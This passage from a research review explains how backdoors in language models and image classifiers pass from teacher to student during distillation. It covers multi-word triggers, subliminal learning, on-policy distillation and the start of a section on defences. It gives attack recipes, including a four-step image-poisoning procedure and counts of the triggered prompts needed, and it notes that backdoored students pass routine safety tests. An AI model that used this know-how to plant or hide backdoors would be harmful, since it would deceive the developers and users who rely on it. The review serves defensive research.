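The three trigger words rarely occur together in the distillation data, so the teacher's answers look normal. But each word is common, and De Muri and colleagues argue that even one of them makes the target behaviour slightly more probable. The third step probably contributes to this, because the teacher sees the trigger words only in poisoned examples and is never fine-tuned to respond normally when just one appears.

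A simple model, in which evidence adds up more neatly than in real networks, shows how small shifts could accumulate. Suppose the log-odds of a French answer are −8 without any trigger words, and each word adds 3. The probability of French is then about 0.03% with no trigger words, 0.7% with one, 12% with two and 73% with all three. With one word the teacher still almost always answers in English, but a student trained on its probabilities learns the shift from 0.03% to 0.7%. If the student learns this shift for each word separately, it may respond strongly to all three together, even though it has never seen that combination.

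An experiment with Alpaca supports the explanation. De Muri and colleagues first removed every instruction that contained a trigger word, then gradually put them back, distilling a new student each time. The more of these instructions the data contained, the better the backdoor transferred. Most of the effect came from instructions with exactly one trigger word, which are much more common than those with two or three. A backdoor with a single-word trigger transferred poorly.

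In the main experiments, a Llama 3.1 teacher with 8 billion weights passed the backdoor to a Llama 3.2 student with 3 billion. Attack success rates on the student reached about 60%. De Muri and colleagues tried all combinations of four datasets, which covered general instructions, real conversations, mathematics and code. The backdoor for harmful requests transferred in almost all of them, so the attacker didn't have to guess the dataset correctly. The researchers attribute this to the trigger words being ordinary English words that appear in every dataset. With French as the target, words chosen from Alpaca transferred well to other datasets, but words chosen from the mathematics data did not.

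Wrong guesses about the distillation dataset hurt the attack more in a separate test. With trigger words chosen only from Alpaca, the attack success rate was 23.9% for a student distilled on Alpaca, but 7.8% on the conversations and 8.9% on code. Students of a clean teacher answered about 10% of harmful requests anyway, so the two lower figures are weak evidence that anything transferred. When the attacker drew words from all three datasets, the rates were 16.9%, 59.9% and 36.9%. An attacker can therefore cover several likely datasets at once, though the attack then succeeds less often on the original one.

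De Muri and colleagues repeated the attack on other models, with Alpaca as both the guessed and the actual dataset. The table gives the percentage of responses that showed the target behaviour.

| Teacher and student | Target | Teacher, no trigger | Teacher, trigger | Student, no trigger | Student, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B to Qwen2.5 3B | Harmful answers | 4.3 | 98.4 | 45.3 | 63.3 |
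| Llama 2 7B to Llama 2 7B | Harmful answers | 3.1 | 96.3 | 5.1 | 25.3 |
| Llama 2 7B to Mistral 7B | Harmful answers | 4.0 | 98.1 | 21.1 | 20.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B to Qwen2.5 3B | French | 2.8 | 82.9 | 1.7 | 49.7 |
| Llama 2 7B to Llama 2 7B | French | 4.1 | 89.8 | 1.9 | 62.8 |
| Llama 2 7B to Mistral 7B | French | 4.1 | 89.8 | 3.3 | 68.6 |

The French results show clear transfer of a backdoor, since the students rarely used French without the trigger. Two of the three results for harmful answers don't show clear transfer, because the Mistral student answered about a fifth of harmful requests with or without the trigger, and the Qwen student answered nearly half without it. Distillation had damaged these students' safety training even when the trigger was absent, so their developers could detect the damage with a routine safety test.

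### Probabilities pass on more than text

De Muri and colleagues used logit distillation. Mansurov and colleagues compared it with sequence distillation. Their teacher models refuse every request that contains the trigger, always with the same one-sentence apology.

They trained students in four ways, using each of the two kinds of distillation with each of two datasets. One dataset had 3,000 open questions from Dolly, a public instruction dataset, and the other had 3,000 number sequences. They tested a T-MTB trigger made of the words "name", "difference" and "many", along with three arbitrary triggers. The table gives the percentage of triggered prompts that the models refused. Except in the last row, the teacher and student are both Gemma models with 4 billion weights.

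| Trigger | Before distillation | Sequence, numbers | Logit, numbers | Sequence, Dolly | Logit, Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| name, difference, many | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 85.5 |
| BadMagic | 4.0 | 3.5 | 10.5 | 2.5 | 41.5 |
| 86465 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 35.0 | 2.0 | 44.0 |
| 19152 | 5.0 | 1.5 | 16.0 | 2.5 | 46.0 |
| Average, four students and four triggers | 2.2 | 2.1 | 9.9 | 1.3 | 31.0 |

Sequence distillation transferred essentially nothing. The best result came from logit distillation on the same Dolly questions, which produced a student that refused 85.5% of triggered prompts but only 4% of clean ones. With the same trigger, the other three students refused 69.0%, 56.5% and 19.0%. The trigger's three words had almost no effect on any student before distillation, so they do not by themselves make models without the backdoor refuse.

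The 85.5% result does not show that a backdoor can transfer without any exposure to its trigger, because the student saw the individual trigger words many times. Mansurov and colleagues chose "name", "difference" and "many" because they were frequent in the distillation data. The results for number sequences are also consistent with this exposure helping the backdoor transfer. The trigger 86465, whose digits appear throughout such data, reached 35.0%, while the three English words reached 2.0%.

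However, exposure to parts of the trigger does not easily explain the 41.5% result for "BadMagic", which is unlikely to appear in 3,000 general questions. De Muri and colleagues found no comparable transfer of the "SUDO" backdoor. A single sentence of refusal may be easier to transfer than a willingness to answer many different harmful requests, but neither group tested this. Mansurov and colleagues ran most of their experiments once, so small differences between results may be noise.

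The students also paraphrased the refusal, so a search for the attacker's exact sentence found it in none of their answers, even those of the student that refused 85.5% of triggered prompts. A developer using only that search would have found no sign of a backdoor in any student. Mansurov and colleagues therefore relied on a language model to judge the answers, and it agreed with human labels on 98% of a sample of 50.

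Sequence distillation can transfer other things a teacher has learned. Mansurov and colleagues fine-tuned a teacher on ARC-Challenge, a set of science exam questions, and had it write number sequences. A small Qwen student trained on these sequences scored 56.3% on held-out ARC questions, compared with 47.4% when trained on number sequences from an ordinary teacher. Mansurov and colleagues suggest that training on exam questions changes a teacher's outputs broadly, whereas a backdoor leaves them almost unchanged unless the trigger is present.

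### Subliminal learning

The ARC result is an example of subliminal learning, in which a student model acquires a trait from data unrelated to that trait. Cloud and colleagues introduced the idea in 2025. They instructed a language model to love owls and had it write number sequences, then trained the same model, without the instruction, on these sequences. The student began to name owls as its favourite animal.

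Cloud and colleagues explain this with an argument about gradients. Suppose teacher and student start from the same weights $\theta_0$, and the teacher's training moves it a small distance $\varepsilon$ in direction $\Delta$, so that its weights are $\theta_0+\varepsilon\Delta$. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs on some input $x$ with respect to its weights. On that input, the teacher's outputs have changed by approximately $\varepsilon J\Delta$. If the student learns by reducing the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its first step with learning rate $\eta$ is

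$$\delta\theta \approx \eta\,\varepsilon\,J^{\top}J\Delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta\theta^{\top}\Delta \approx \eta\,\varepsilon\,\|J\Delta\|^2 \ge 0.$$

The student's step therefore never points away from the direction the teacher took. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) shows that a small enough step with a positive value of $\delta\theta^{\top}\Delta$ brings the student's weights closer to the teacher's. The input $x$ can be a number sequence, a photograph or random noise, as long as the teacher's outputs on it have changed. If they haven't changed on any of the distillation data, then $J\Delta=0$ and nothing transfers, which agrees with the argument from clean inputs.

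To apply this to a backdoor, suppose the teacher took one small gradient step to reduce its loss on triggered examples. Then $\Delta$ points in the direction that reduces this loss fastest. The student's step has a positive component in this direction, so it also lowers the student's loss on triggered examples, even though the student never trained on any.

The argument covers only the student's first training step, near the starting point it shares with the teacher. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that later steps may not stay aligned with the teacher's direction. When a teacher moves further from the start, its outputs give the student a stronger signal, but the student may recover a smaller fraction of the teacher's change.

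In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested the argument over a full training run, using Cloud and colleagues' experiment with a small classifier of handwritten digits. The network has ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs that mean nothing. The teacher learns to classify digits with the ten outputs. Its extra outputs change only because they depend on the same inner layers, as *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) explains. The student starts from the same initial weights as the teacher and learns to match only the extra outputs, on images of random noise.

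Without training on any digits, the student classified an average of 55.3% of them correctly, compared with 10% by chance. Kitkana and Arora found that the student's gradient was very slightly aligned with the gradient for classifying digits. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, averaged only 0.0075 but was positive on 78% of steps. When they removed the aligned part of each gradient, the student matched the extra outputs as well as before, but its accuracy on digits fell to 10.1%. In this experiment, a weak alignment sustained over many steps caused the transfer.

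### A backdoor transferred through number sequences

A backdoor is more complex than a preference for owls because the student must learn both a behaviour and when to show it. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tested whether number sequences can transfer both. They made the teachers by fine-tuning a Qwen3.5 model with 9 billion weights to answer in French if the prompt contained a female name and in English otherwise. The teachers used French for 95.5% of prompts with female names and never for other prompts.

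Each teacher then generated 200,000 number sequences, which contained no names or French. The researchers dropped every sequence that the original model would have produced identically. They ranked the rest by how much more probable they were under the teacher than under the original model, and kept the top half, about 90,000. They trained students on the teacher's 32 most probable tokens at each position, restricted to the 29 tokens that can occur in a number sequence. The training data therefore never included a probability for a French word.

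After 16 passes over the data, the students answered in French for an average of 23.5% of prompts with female names (15.0%, 16.8% and 38.8% in the three runs), and for none of those with male names or no name. They also used French for 20.2% of prompts with female names that the teacher had not seen in training, so they had learned something about female names in general.

In a further experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained the student on only the number sequences, 4.5 million of them, without the teacher's probabilities. The student first answered in French after about 3.4 million training examples. The rate of French answers to prompts with female names reached 17.0%, then fell to 8.5% by the end of training, while the rate for other prompts stayed at zero. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of removing the probabilities, because it also used different training settings and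 a different kind of teacher, which Dubiński and colleagues created by adding a fixed vector to the original model's internal activations.

This result seems to contradict that of Mansurov and colleagues, whose student models learned no backdoor from sampled number sequences. The amount of training could explain the difference. Mansurov and colleagues trained on 3,000 sequences three times, for a total of 9,000 examples, while the student in the other experiment needed almost 400 times as many examples before it produced any French. The Mansurov result therefore shows only that a few thousand sequences were not enough.

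The two groups agree more closely on logit distillation, where both found some transfer through number sequences. Dubiński and colleagues again used much more data, about 1.4 million training examples, and selected the sequences most typical of the teacher. A developer who generates data from a downloaded teacher would have no reason to make that selection, but an attacker who publishes a ready-made dataset could easily do so.

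Which weights are trained also matters. Dubiński and colleagues used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. They applied it only to the attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the text. When they applied LoRA to all layers, the rate of French never exceeded 1.0%. Mansurov and colleagues trained all the weights of their models, which may have made transfer harder.

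Researchers disagree about how general this obstacle is. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reports that preferences did not transfer in three language models when all weights were trained. Transfer also failed with plain gradient descent, and was reliable only with an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) did obtain transfer by training all weights with plain gradient descent at a higher learning rate, though in a much smaller model with 160 million weights.

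The triggers also differed. A model already distinguishes female names from male ones, so the student only has to connect that distinction with French, whereas it has no existing concept for "BadMagic" or 86465. Nobody has varied the data, the trained weights and the trigger one at a time, so the importance of each remains unknown.

### Must teacher and student start from the same weights?

The gradient argument assumes that the teacher and student start from the same weights. A change in the direction $\Delta$ could have a completely different effect in a network with other weights. Experiments by Cloud and colleagues seemed to confirm this, since the preference for owls did not transfer from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

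Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, argue that a preference can transfer only if teacher and student share starting weights. They think a model that prefers owls generates slightly different numbers because of accidental connections in its weights, and only a student with the same connections can acquire the preference from those numbers. To test this, they added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy copy as both teacher and student. The transfer became 1.9 times as strong in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as strong in a Llama model, whereas noise should have weakened it if meaningful associations carried the preference. This is good evidence that accidental structure can carry a preference. But the teacher and student always had the same noise, so the experiment didn't test whether transfer can occur without shared starting weights.

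Tang and colleagues tested this on families of small models whose developers varied the starting weights and the training data separately. They counted the runs in which a student trained on a biased teacher's numbers preferred the target animal more strongly than every comparison student trained on an unbiased teacher's numbers. This happened in 97% of runs when teacher and student were the same Pythia model, with a median increase of 35.3 percentage points in the probability of the animal. It happened in 19% of runs when the models differed in both starting weights and the order of their training data, with a median increase of 0.8 points in those runs. Transfer also occurred between models of different sizes and designs, more often than chance could explain.

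Preferences can therefore transfer without shared starting weights, but in Pythia the effect is far weaker without them. In OLMo, another family of models, the difference was smaller, with median increases of 9.6 points with shared weights and 2.5 points without. Tang and colleagues offer evidence that the frequencies of the numbers can carry part of a preference. When they replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies, 40% to 92% of the transfer between copies of the same Pythia model remained. A different model may learn more easily from a change in how often each number appears than from a pattern that depends on exact weights.

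Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage to using the same model as teacher and student in logit distillation. The students generated ordinary text, and the teacher supplied probabilities for each position. A preference for bears transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. But the teacher's probabilities include those for animal names, so the training signal partly contains the preference itself. When Tang and colleagues removed animal names from the loss in a test with two sizes of Pythia, almost nothing transferred from the smaller model to the larger.

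These experiments concern preferences, and none tests whether a backdoor can transfer subliminally between different models. In the nearest test, Dubiński and colleagues tried to pass an ability to count letters from a Qwen model to a Nemotron model. The student scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for a student of an untrained Qwen teacher. Results from Mansurov and colleagues are consistent with backdoors transferring somewhat better when teacher and student share a starting model. With the "BadMagic" trigger and Dolly questions, the Gemma student that shared its teacher's starting model refused 41.5% of prompts, while a smaller Gemma student refused 17.0%. But the larger student may simply have been better at imitating its teacher.

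A developer who distills into a different model family is probably safer from backdoors that depend on subliminal learning, but not much safer from T-MTB. T-MTB's trigger words appear in the distillation data, so the student can learn their effect directly from the teacher's probabilities. De Muri and colleagues' French backdoor worked 68.6% of the time after distillation from Llama 2 into Mistral, slightly more often than after distillation into Llama 2 itself.

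## Triggers placed in the distillation data

Developers often collect distillation data from public datasets and web pages, or use prompts that the teacher's publisher supplies. An attacker who can add inputs to this data can expose the student to the trigger directly, so the backdoor no longer has to transfer through the teacher's answers to ordinary inputs. The attacker can't write the teacher's answers, so the added inputs help only if the teacher already responds to them as the attacker wants. A backdoored teacher is designed to do this, but an attacker can also craft inputs that produce the wanted answers from a clean teacher.

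### Images that fool a clean teacher

Suppose an attacker pastes a white square onto photographs of deer, labels them "frog" and adds them to the distillation data. A clean teacher still classifies the animals as deer, so its probabilities conflict with the labels the student is trained on. *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation* tested this ordinary form of poisoning on CIFAR-10. The attack success rate was close to 100% when the student learned only from labels ($\alpha=0$) and close to zero when it learned only from the teacher ($\alpha=1$).

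The paper's own attack alters the deer first, in four steps.

1. The attacker adds a faint perturbation to a photograph of a deer until the clean teacher classifies it as a frog.
2. The attacker pastes a white square of 3 by 3 pixels into the bottom right corner.
3. The attacker checks that the teacher still classifies the image as a frog, and returns to the first step if it doesn't.
4. The attacker adds the image to the distillation data with the label "frog".

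The label and the teacher's prediction are now both "frog", so both parts of the loss train the student to output "frog". The student could learn to associate this output with the perturbation or with the square. The square is the more consistent cue because it is always the same, while the attacker computes a new perturbation for every photograph. To use the backdoor, the attacker adds only the square to an ordinary photograph.

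The most effective perturbations came from methods that take many small steps along the teacher's gradient. With projected gradient descent, one such method, the student classified 99% of deer images containing the square as frogs, compared with 3% to 4% for a student distilled on clean data. The result was the same at $\alpha=1$, where the developer ignores the labels, so an attacker who contributes only unlabelled images can succeed. However, the method needs the teacher's gradients, so it best suits teachers whose weights are public.

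Other perturbations were much less effective. A method that takes a single large step gave success rates of 68% at $\alpha=0.5$ and 24% at $\alpha=1$. The Carlini–Wagner method, which looks for a very small change that alters the answer, gave 13% and 6%. The paper suggests that the teacher's answers to such images are less stable, or that the student learned to recognise the perturbation instead of the square.

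The attack also works with fewer poisoned images. When the attacker replaced 10% of the deer images in the distillation data, about 75% of deer images with the trigger were classified as frogs. This rate rose to more than 95% when the attacker replaced all the deer images, with most of the increase occurring before replacement reached 60%. The replacement percentages refer only to deer, which make up 5,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, so replacing 10% means changing 500 images, or 1% of the data.

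Clean accuracy stayed near 75% at every poisoning rate, but this average covers all ten classes. At the highest rate, the student was trained without any unaltered deer images, so it may also have misclassified many deer images without the square. Even if it misclassified half of the clean deer images, overall accuracy would fall by only 5 percentage points.

The attack also worked on larger photographs. The attacker used an image generator to produce pictures partway between a Chihuahua and an Egyptian cat, and kept those that still looked like Chihuahuas to a person but that the teacher classified as cats. When distillation gave equal weight to the labels and the teacher's outputs, students classified 94% to 98% of triggered Chihuahuas as cats. The attack doesn't account for all of these errors, because transformer students distilled on clean data also made this mistake on 29% and 39% of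 triggered Chihuahuas. The experiments used only one pair of classes for each kind of photograph, and it may be easier to make a student mistake a deer for a frog than for a truck.

### On-policy distillation from a backdoored teacher

If the teacher has a backdoor, the attacker only needs to add a few prompts containing the trigger to the distillation data. The teacher then responds with the target behaviour. Two groups tested this with on-policy distillation, an increasingly common way to improve language models after their initial training. The method repeats three steps.

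1. The student writes a response to a prompt.
2. The teacher computes its own probabilities for the next token at each position in that response.
3. The developer adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

Ordinary distillation uses text that the teacher or a person has written, which may contain few of the student's typical mistakes. In on-policy distillation, the teacher corrects the text that the student actually produces. A common loss is

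$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim p_S}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{k=1}^{|y|}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_S(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\,\|\,p_T(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\big)\right],$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the student's response, $|y|$ is its length in tokens and $y_{<k}$ is the part before position $k$. Researchers call this the reverse KL divergence, because the student and teacher have changed places compared with the standard distillation loss. The standard version mainly penalises a student for giving low probability to tokens that the teacher considers likely. The reverse version mainly penalises it for giving high probability to tokens that the teacher considers unlikely.

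A backdoor would not obviously transfer this way, because a student with normal safety training refuses harmful requests. The teacher therefore has only refusals to score at first, and the training data contain no harmful answers for the student to copy.

Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel*, tested whether on-policy distillation propagates backdoors. They trained teachers to answer harmful requests if the prompt contained a particular uncommon word, which they placed in a sentence of irrelevant background. In one example, the trigger is "atlas", and a request for help with shoplifting follows a sentence about an atlas lying beside some planning notes. Replacing "atlas" with "map" removes the trigger. The teachers had attack success rates of at least 85% and false trigger rates of at most 10%.

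Fu and colleagues then distilled these teachers into clean students on about 10,000 prompts, using each prompt once. They tested four pairs of models from the Llama and Qwen families, with students of 1 billion to 8 billion weights. When 0.5% of the prompts (about 50) contained the trigger, the attack success rate was between 31.7% and 71.7%, depending on the pair. At 2%, it reached 89.2% in the most vulnerable student.

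Other behaviours transferred too. At 2% exposure, a trigger that made students label positive film reviews as negative worked more than 90% of the time in all four. A trigger that made students write like pirates worked 69% to 77% of the time.

Fu and colleagues also compared on-policy distillation with three older methods, using a 3-billion-parameter Llama model as both teacher and student. Exposure was 2%, and every method trained for the same number of steps. The table shows rates in percent, with their variation across runs.

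| Method | Who writes the text | Attack success | False triggers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy, reverse KL | Student | 89.2 ± 8.8 | 15.8 ± 13.8 | 73.3 ± 11.8 |
| Sequence distillation | Teacher | 56.7 ± 10.4 | 6.7 ± 2.9 | 50.0 ± 13.2 |
| Logit distillation, standard KL | Teacher | 61.7 ± 7.6 | 8.3 ± 2.9 | 53.3 ± 5.8 |
| Logit distillation, reverse KL | Teacher | 53.3 ± 2.9 | 16.7 ± 12.6 | 36.7 ± 10.4 |

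The advantage of on-policy distillation seems to come from training on text that the student writes. The reverse KL divergence does not explain it, because the same loss gave only 53.3% on text that the teacher wrote. Student-written text may work better because the teacher corrects the student at the exact point where it starts to refuse.

Sequence distillation is no longer a safe choice once the distillation data contains triggered prompts. It transferred essentially none of the backdoor in the experiments of Mansurov and colleagues, but their data contained no triggered prompts. Here the teacher wrote harmful answers to the triggered prompts, and the student trained on those answers.

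The exact order of the four methods is uncertain. The percentages are consistent with 20 to 40 test prompts per run, so one prompt could change a rate by 2.5 to 5 percentage points. On-policy distillation's lead is too large to come from one or two prompts, but the differences among the other three methods could easily be noise.

### How harmless responses can carry a backdoor

The student might occasionally write a harmful answer by chance, and the teacher's probabilities would then reinforce such answers. To test this, Fu and colleagues deleted every student response with harmful content and trained only on the rest. The backdoor still transferred, and the attack success rate rose with exposure much as before.

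Harmless responses can carry a backdoor because the teacher also gives probabilities for tokens that the student didn't write. To see how this works, let $p(v)$ be the student's probability for token $v$, and let $q(v)$ and $q_{\oplus}(v)$ be the teacher's probabilities without and with the trigger. Write $\delta(v)=\log\left(q_{\oplus}(v)/q(v)\right)$ for the change that the trigger makes. When Fu and colleagues subtracted the student's loss without the trigger from its loss with the trigger, the terms in $\log p$ cancelled, which left

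$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q_{\oplus})-\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = -\sum_v p(v)\,\delta(v).$$

The gradient of this difference with respect to the student's logit for token $v$ is

$$-p(v)\left[\delta(v)-\sum_u p(u)\,\delta(u)\right].$$

Training moves each logit opposite to its gradient. The trigger therefore raises the student's logit for any token whose $\delta$ is above the average, but only in proportion to the probability the student already gives that token.

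For example, suppose the only possible first words are "Sure" and "Sorry", and the teacher gives "Sure" a probability of 90% with the trigger and 1% without it. Then $\delta$ is about 4.5 for "Sure" and −2.3 for "Sorry". If the student gives "Sure" a probability of 1%, the gradient for that word is about −0.07. If the student gives it 50%, the gradient is about −1.7, which is 25 times as strong. A student that almost always refuses therefore learns the backdoor slowly at first, then much faster as it becomes less likely to refuse.

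Two further experiments changed the teacher's probabilities directly. Fu and colleagues paired each triggered prompt with a version that had the same meaning but no trigger. In the first, "Removed", they averaged the teacher's log-probabilities for the two versions and used the result for both. In the example above, this would give "Sure" a probability of about 23% with or without the trigger. As expected, the difference between the students' attack success and false trigger rates fell almost to zero, since the students were trained on the same probabilities for both versions.

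In the second experiment, "Misdirected", Fu and colleagues kept the difference between the teacher's two sets of probabilities but swapped the sets in half of the pairs. The students still received probabilities that favoured harmful answers, but these no longer consistently accompanied the trigger. The backdoor weakened, and in some cases the students behaved worse without the trigger than with it. A backdoor therefore transfers only if the teacher's probabilities change in a consistent direction when the trigger is present. Fu and colleagues used this finding to design a defence that checks whether rewording a prompt changes the teacher's probabilities.

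### Does the student inherit the backdoor or learn it from the data?

When a backdoored teacher generates the target answer to a triggered prompt, the prompt and answer form the same kind of poisoned example that an attacker would plant in an ordinary training set. The student might learn a backdoor from these examples alone, in which case the inputs that trigger it could differ from those that trigger the teacher's.

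Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited or Learned?*, designed experiments to separate these possibilities. Their trigger was the string "tq", and the target behaviour was a fixed refusal sentence. They inserted the trigger at a random place between words in some experiments and appended it to the instruction in others. They used teachers with 3 or 4 billion weights from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, and distilled each into a smaller model of the same family. The distillation data had 3,000 prompts, 150 of which contained the trigger. The teachers wrote all the responses, and the students learned from both the text and the teachers' probabilities.

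The researchers tested every model on 120 instructions, with the trigger, without it, and with each of six other two-letter strings, such as "zx" and "qv". They sampled eight responses to each version. If $A$ is the share of responses that begin with the refusal when "tq" is present, and $C_j$ is the share with the $j$-th control string, the model's selectivity is

$$S = A-\frac{1}{6}\sum_{j=1}^{6}C_j.$$

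A model has a selectivity of 1 if it refuses only when it receives "tq", and 0 if it refuses just as often with any odd string, even if its attack success rate is high.

With randomly placed triggers, the Qwen teachers refused 96% of instructions with "tq" and 51% of those with a control string, a selectivity of about 0.45. Their students refused 16% and 19%, a selectivity of −0.03. Selectivity fell by 0.48, and the backdoor essentially failed to transfer.

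The Qwen teachers trained with appended triggers refused 99.5% of instructions ending in "tq" and 99.0% of those ending in a control string. Their selectivity, the difference between these two rates, was only 0.005 because they had learned to refuse after almost any strange ending. Their students refused 95.0% of instructions with "tq" and 43.7% with the control string, for a selectivity of 0.51. Simple copying can't explain why the students' backdoor was more precise than their teachers'.

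The table gives the percentage of instructions that each model refused, averaged over three teachers. The last two columns compare the selectivity of distilled students with that of students trained without a teacher. Sumit and colleagues trained the latter on the same prompts, with human-written answers to the ordinary ones and the fixed refusal for the 150 triggered ones.

| Family and trigger position | Teacher, "tq" | Teacher, controls | Student, "tq" | Student, controls | Selectivity, distilled | Selectivity, no teacher |
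|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, random | 96.3 | 51.4 | 16.1 | 18.6 | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| Qwen, appended | 99.5 | 99.0 | 95.0 | 43.7 | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| Llama, random | 99.5 | 38.3 | 47.4 | 28.4 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| Llama, appended | 100.0 | 70.6 | 96.9 | 5.8 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Gemma, random | 99.9 | 14.1 | 79.2 | 25.5 | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| Gemma, appended | 99.7 | 13.1 | 97.4 | 16.9 | 0.80 | 0.77 |

The Llama and Gemma students learned the appended backdoor almost as well without a teacher, so 150 poisoned examples were enough. Here the backdoored teacher contributed little beyond generating the refusals. The teacher mattered much more for randomly placed triggers. In Gemma, for example, distillation raised the student's selectivity from 0.10 to 0.54.

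Sumit and colleagues suggest that an appended trigger is easier to learn because it always appears in the same position, whereas a randomly placed one appears in 150 different contexts. Their experiments don't prove this explanation.

The Qwen student needed the teacher to learn even the appended trigger. To find out why, the researchers trained students on the teacher's text without its probabilities. These students refused 62% of instructions with "tq", compared with about 10% for students without a teacher and 95% for fully distilled students. The triggered examples were the same with and without the teacher, so the difference must have come from the teacher's answers to the other 2,850 prompts, which had nothing to do with the backdoor. Those answers may have been easier for the student to learn than human writing, which would have left more of its capacity for the poisoned examples.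 The average training loss was 0.6 to 1.0 on the teachers' text and 1.9 to 2.1 on human text.

Testing with the trigger in a different position gave further evidence that students learn from the data. The three Gemma teachers were trained with the trigger "tq" at the end of instructions, but they also responded to 44%, 84% and 89% of instructions with it in the middle. Their students responded to only 10% to 14% of such instructions, but to about 85% to 88% when the trigger was at the end. Gemma students trained without a teacher showed the same pattern. A developer who tested these students only with the trigger in the middle would wrongly conclude that distillation had removed most of the backdoor.

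Sumit and colleagues found that without any triggered prompts in the distillation data, selectivity was within 0.004 of zero in every family. They may have missed some transfer, because they counted only responses that began with the exact target sentence. Students in the experiments of Mansurov and colleagues sometimes acquired a refusal backdoor without seeing the full trigger, but they paraphrased the refusal, so the same count could have missed it. The result from Sumit and colleagues also doesn't apply to T-MTB, whose full trigger need not appear in the data.

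### How many triggered prompts does an attacker need?

Luo, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?*, studied the use of on-policy distillation to make models safer. Their teacher models reliably refused harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Distillation made the students safer on requests without the trigger, and students the same size as their teachers gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of these requests. A standard safety test would therefore have shown an improvement even in students with a strong backdoor.

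Luo and colleagues used about 1,000 prompts but went through them up to 16 times, so the backdoor could develop from very few triggered prompts. The table compares their results with those of the other two groups.

| Study | Teacher and student | Triggered prompts | Passes over the data | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | Four Llama and Qwen pairs | About 50 | 1 | 31.7–71.7 |
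| Luo and colleagues | Qwen 3B to 3B | 10 | 8 | Near 0 |
| Luo and colleagues | Qwen 3B to 3B | 10 | 16 | 67 |
| Luo and colleagues | Qwen 7B to 7B | 10 | 16 | 27 |
| Luo and colleagues | Qwen 3B to 1.5B | 10 | 16 | Near 0 |
| Luo and colleagues | Qwen 3B to 1.5B | 30 | 16 | 81 |
| Sumit and colleagues | Qwen 3B to 0.5B, appended trigger | 60 | 2 | 7 |
| Sumit and colleagues | Qwen 3B to 0.5B, appended trigger | 150 | 2 | 95 |

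The risk depends on both the number of triggered prompts and how many times the student trains on them. Ten prompts, each used 16 times, gave the student 160 chances to learn the backdoor. In the successful attacks in the table, the number of chances ranges from about 50 to 480. The number needed varies between students, since 160 chances were enough for one Qwen student but not for a smaller one.

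The sudden rise between 8 and 16 passes fits the gradient calculation above, in which learning accelerates once the student gives the harmful answer some probability. Luo and colleagues found that the overlap between the student's likely tokens and the teacher's grew slowly while attack success was near zero, and then the two rose together. A developer who stopped early and found no backdoor could therefore create one by training for longer on the same data.

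The way the developer computes the loss also affects how quickly the student learns the backdoor. Comparing probabilities for the whole vocabulary takes a lot of computation, so many developers use only the token that the student wrote, or its few most likely tokens. If the student gives "Sure" a probability of 1%, it will write that word in only about one response in 100, so a loss that uses only the written token rarely gives it direct feedback on the word. With 10 triggered prompts and 12 passes, the attack success rate was near zero when the loss used only the written token, but above 40% when it used the 4 or 16 most likely tokens.

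This may also explain a disagreement between the two on-policy studies. With 3% exposure and their standard amount of training, Luo and colleagues found almost no transfer from a larger model to a smaller one, although success rates were about 67% and 50% in pairs of equal size. Fu and colleagues found substantial transfer to smaller students at 0.5% exposure. They used the whole vocabulary, so the student received feedback on the harmful answer even when that answer was very unlikely. But the two groups used different teachers, triggers and training data.

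None of these studies shows what share of triggered prompts is safe in a much larger dataset. When Souly and colleagues trained language models from scratch, the number of poisoned documents mattered more than their share. If the same is true of distillation, 150 triggered prompts could be as dangerous among 3 million as among 3,000. Sumit and colleagues kept their dataset the same size, so they could not separate the two effects. The models were also small by current standards. The largest student had 8 billion weights, and the Qwen student that needed at least 60 triggered prompts had half a billion.

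## Checking and cleaning teachers and students

A developer who distils from an untrusted teacher can look for a backdoor before training, try to block it during training, or test and repair the student afterwards, but each measure requires something the developer may not have.

| Stage | Measure | Clean data | Access to the teacher | What it assumes about the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Reconstruct likely triggers | Some images | Weights | A small, fixed pattern that works on the teacher |
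| Before or after | Repair a model by fine-tuning and distillation | A small labelled set | Weights | Nothing |
| During | Correct the teacher's inner layers | Labelled images | Weights | Nothing in principle |
| During | Compare each prompt with a rewording | None | Probabilities | An uncommon word |
| During | Train only on the teacher's text | None | Text | It is absent from the distillation data |
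| After | Compare student and teacher on the same inputs | Ordinary prompts | Text | The developer can guess it |

### Searching the teacher for a trigger

Neural Cleanse (2019) tries to reconstruct a backdoor's trigger from an image classifier's behaviour. In a backdoored classifier, changing a few pixels can move almost any image into the target class, while moving images into other classes takes larger changes. The search has four steps.

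1. The developer picks a class $c$ and looks for a mask $m$, which sets how strongly each pixel changes, and a pattern $\Delta$, which sets the new pixel values. Over a set of clean images, the search minimises
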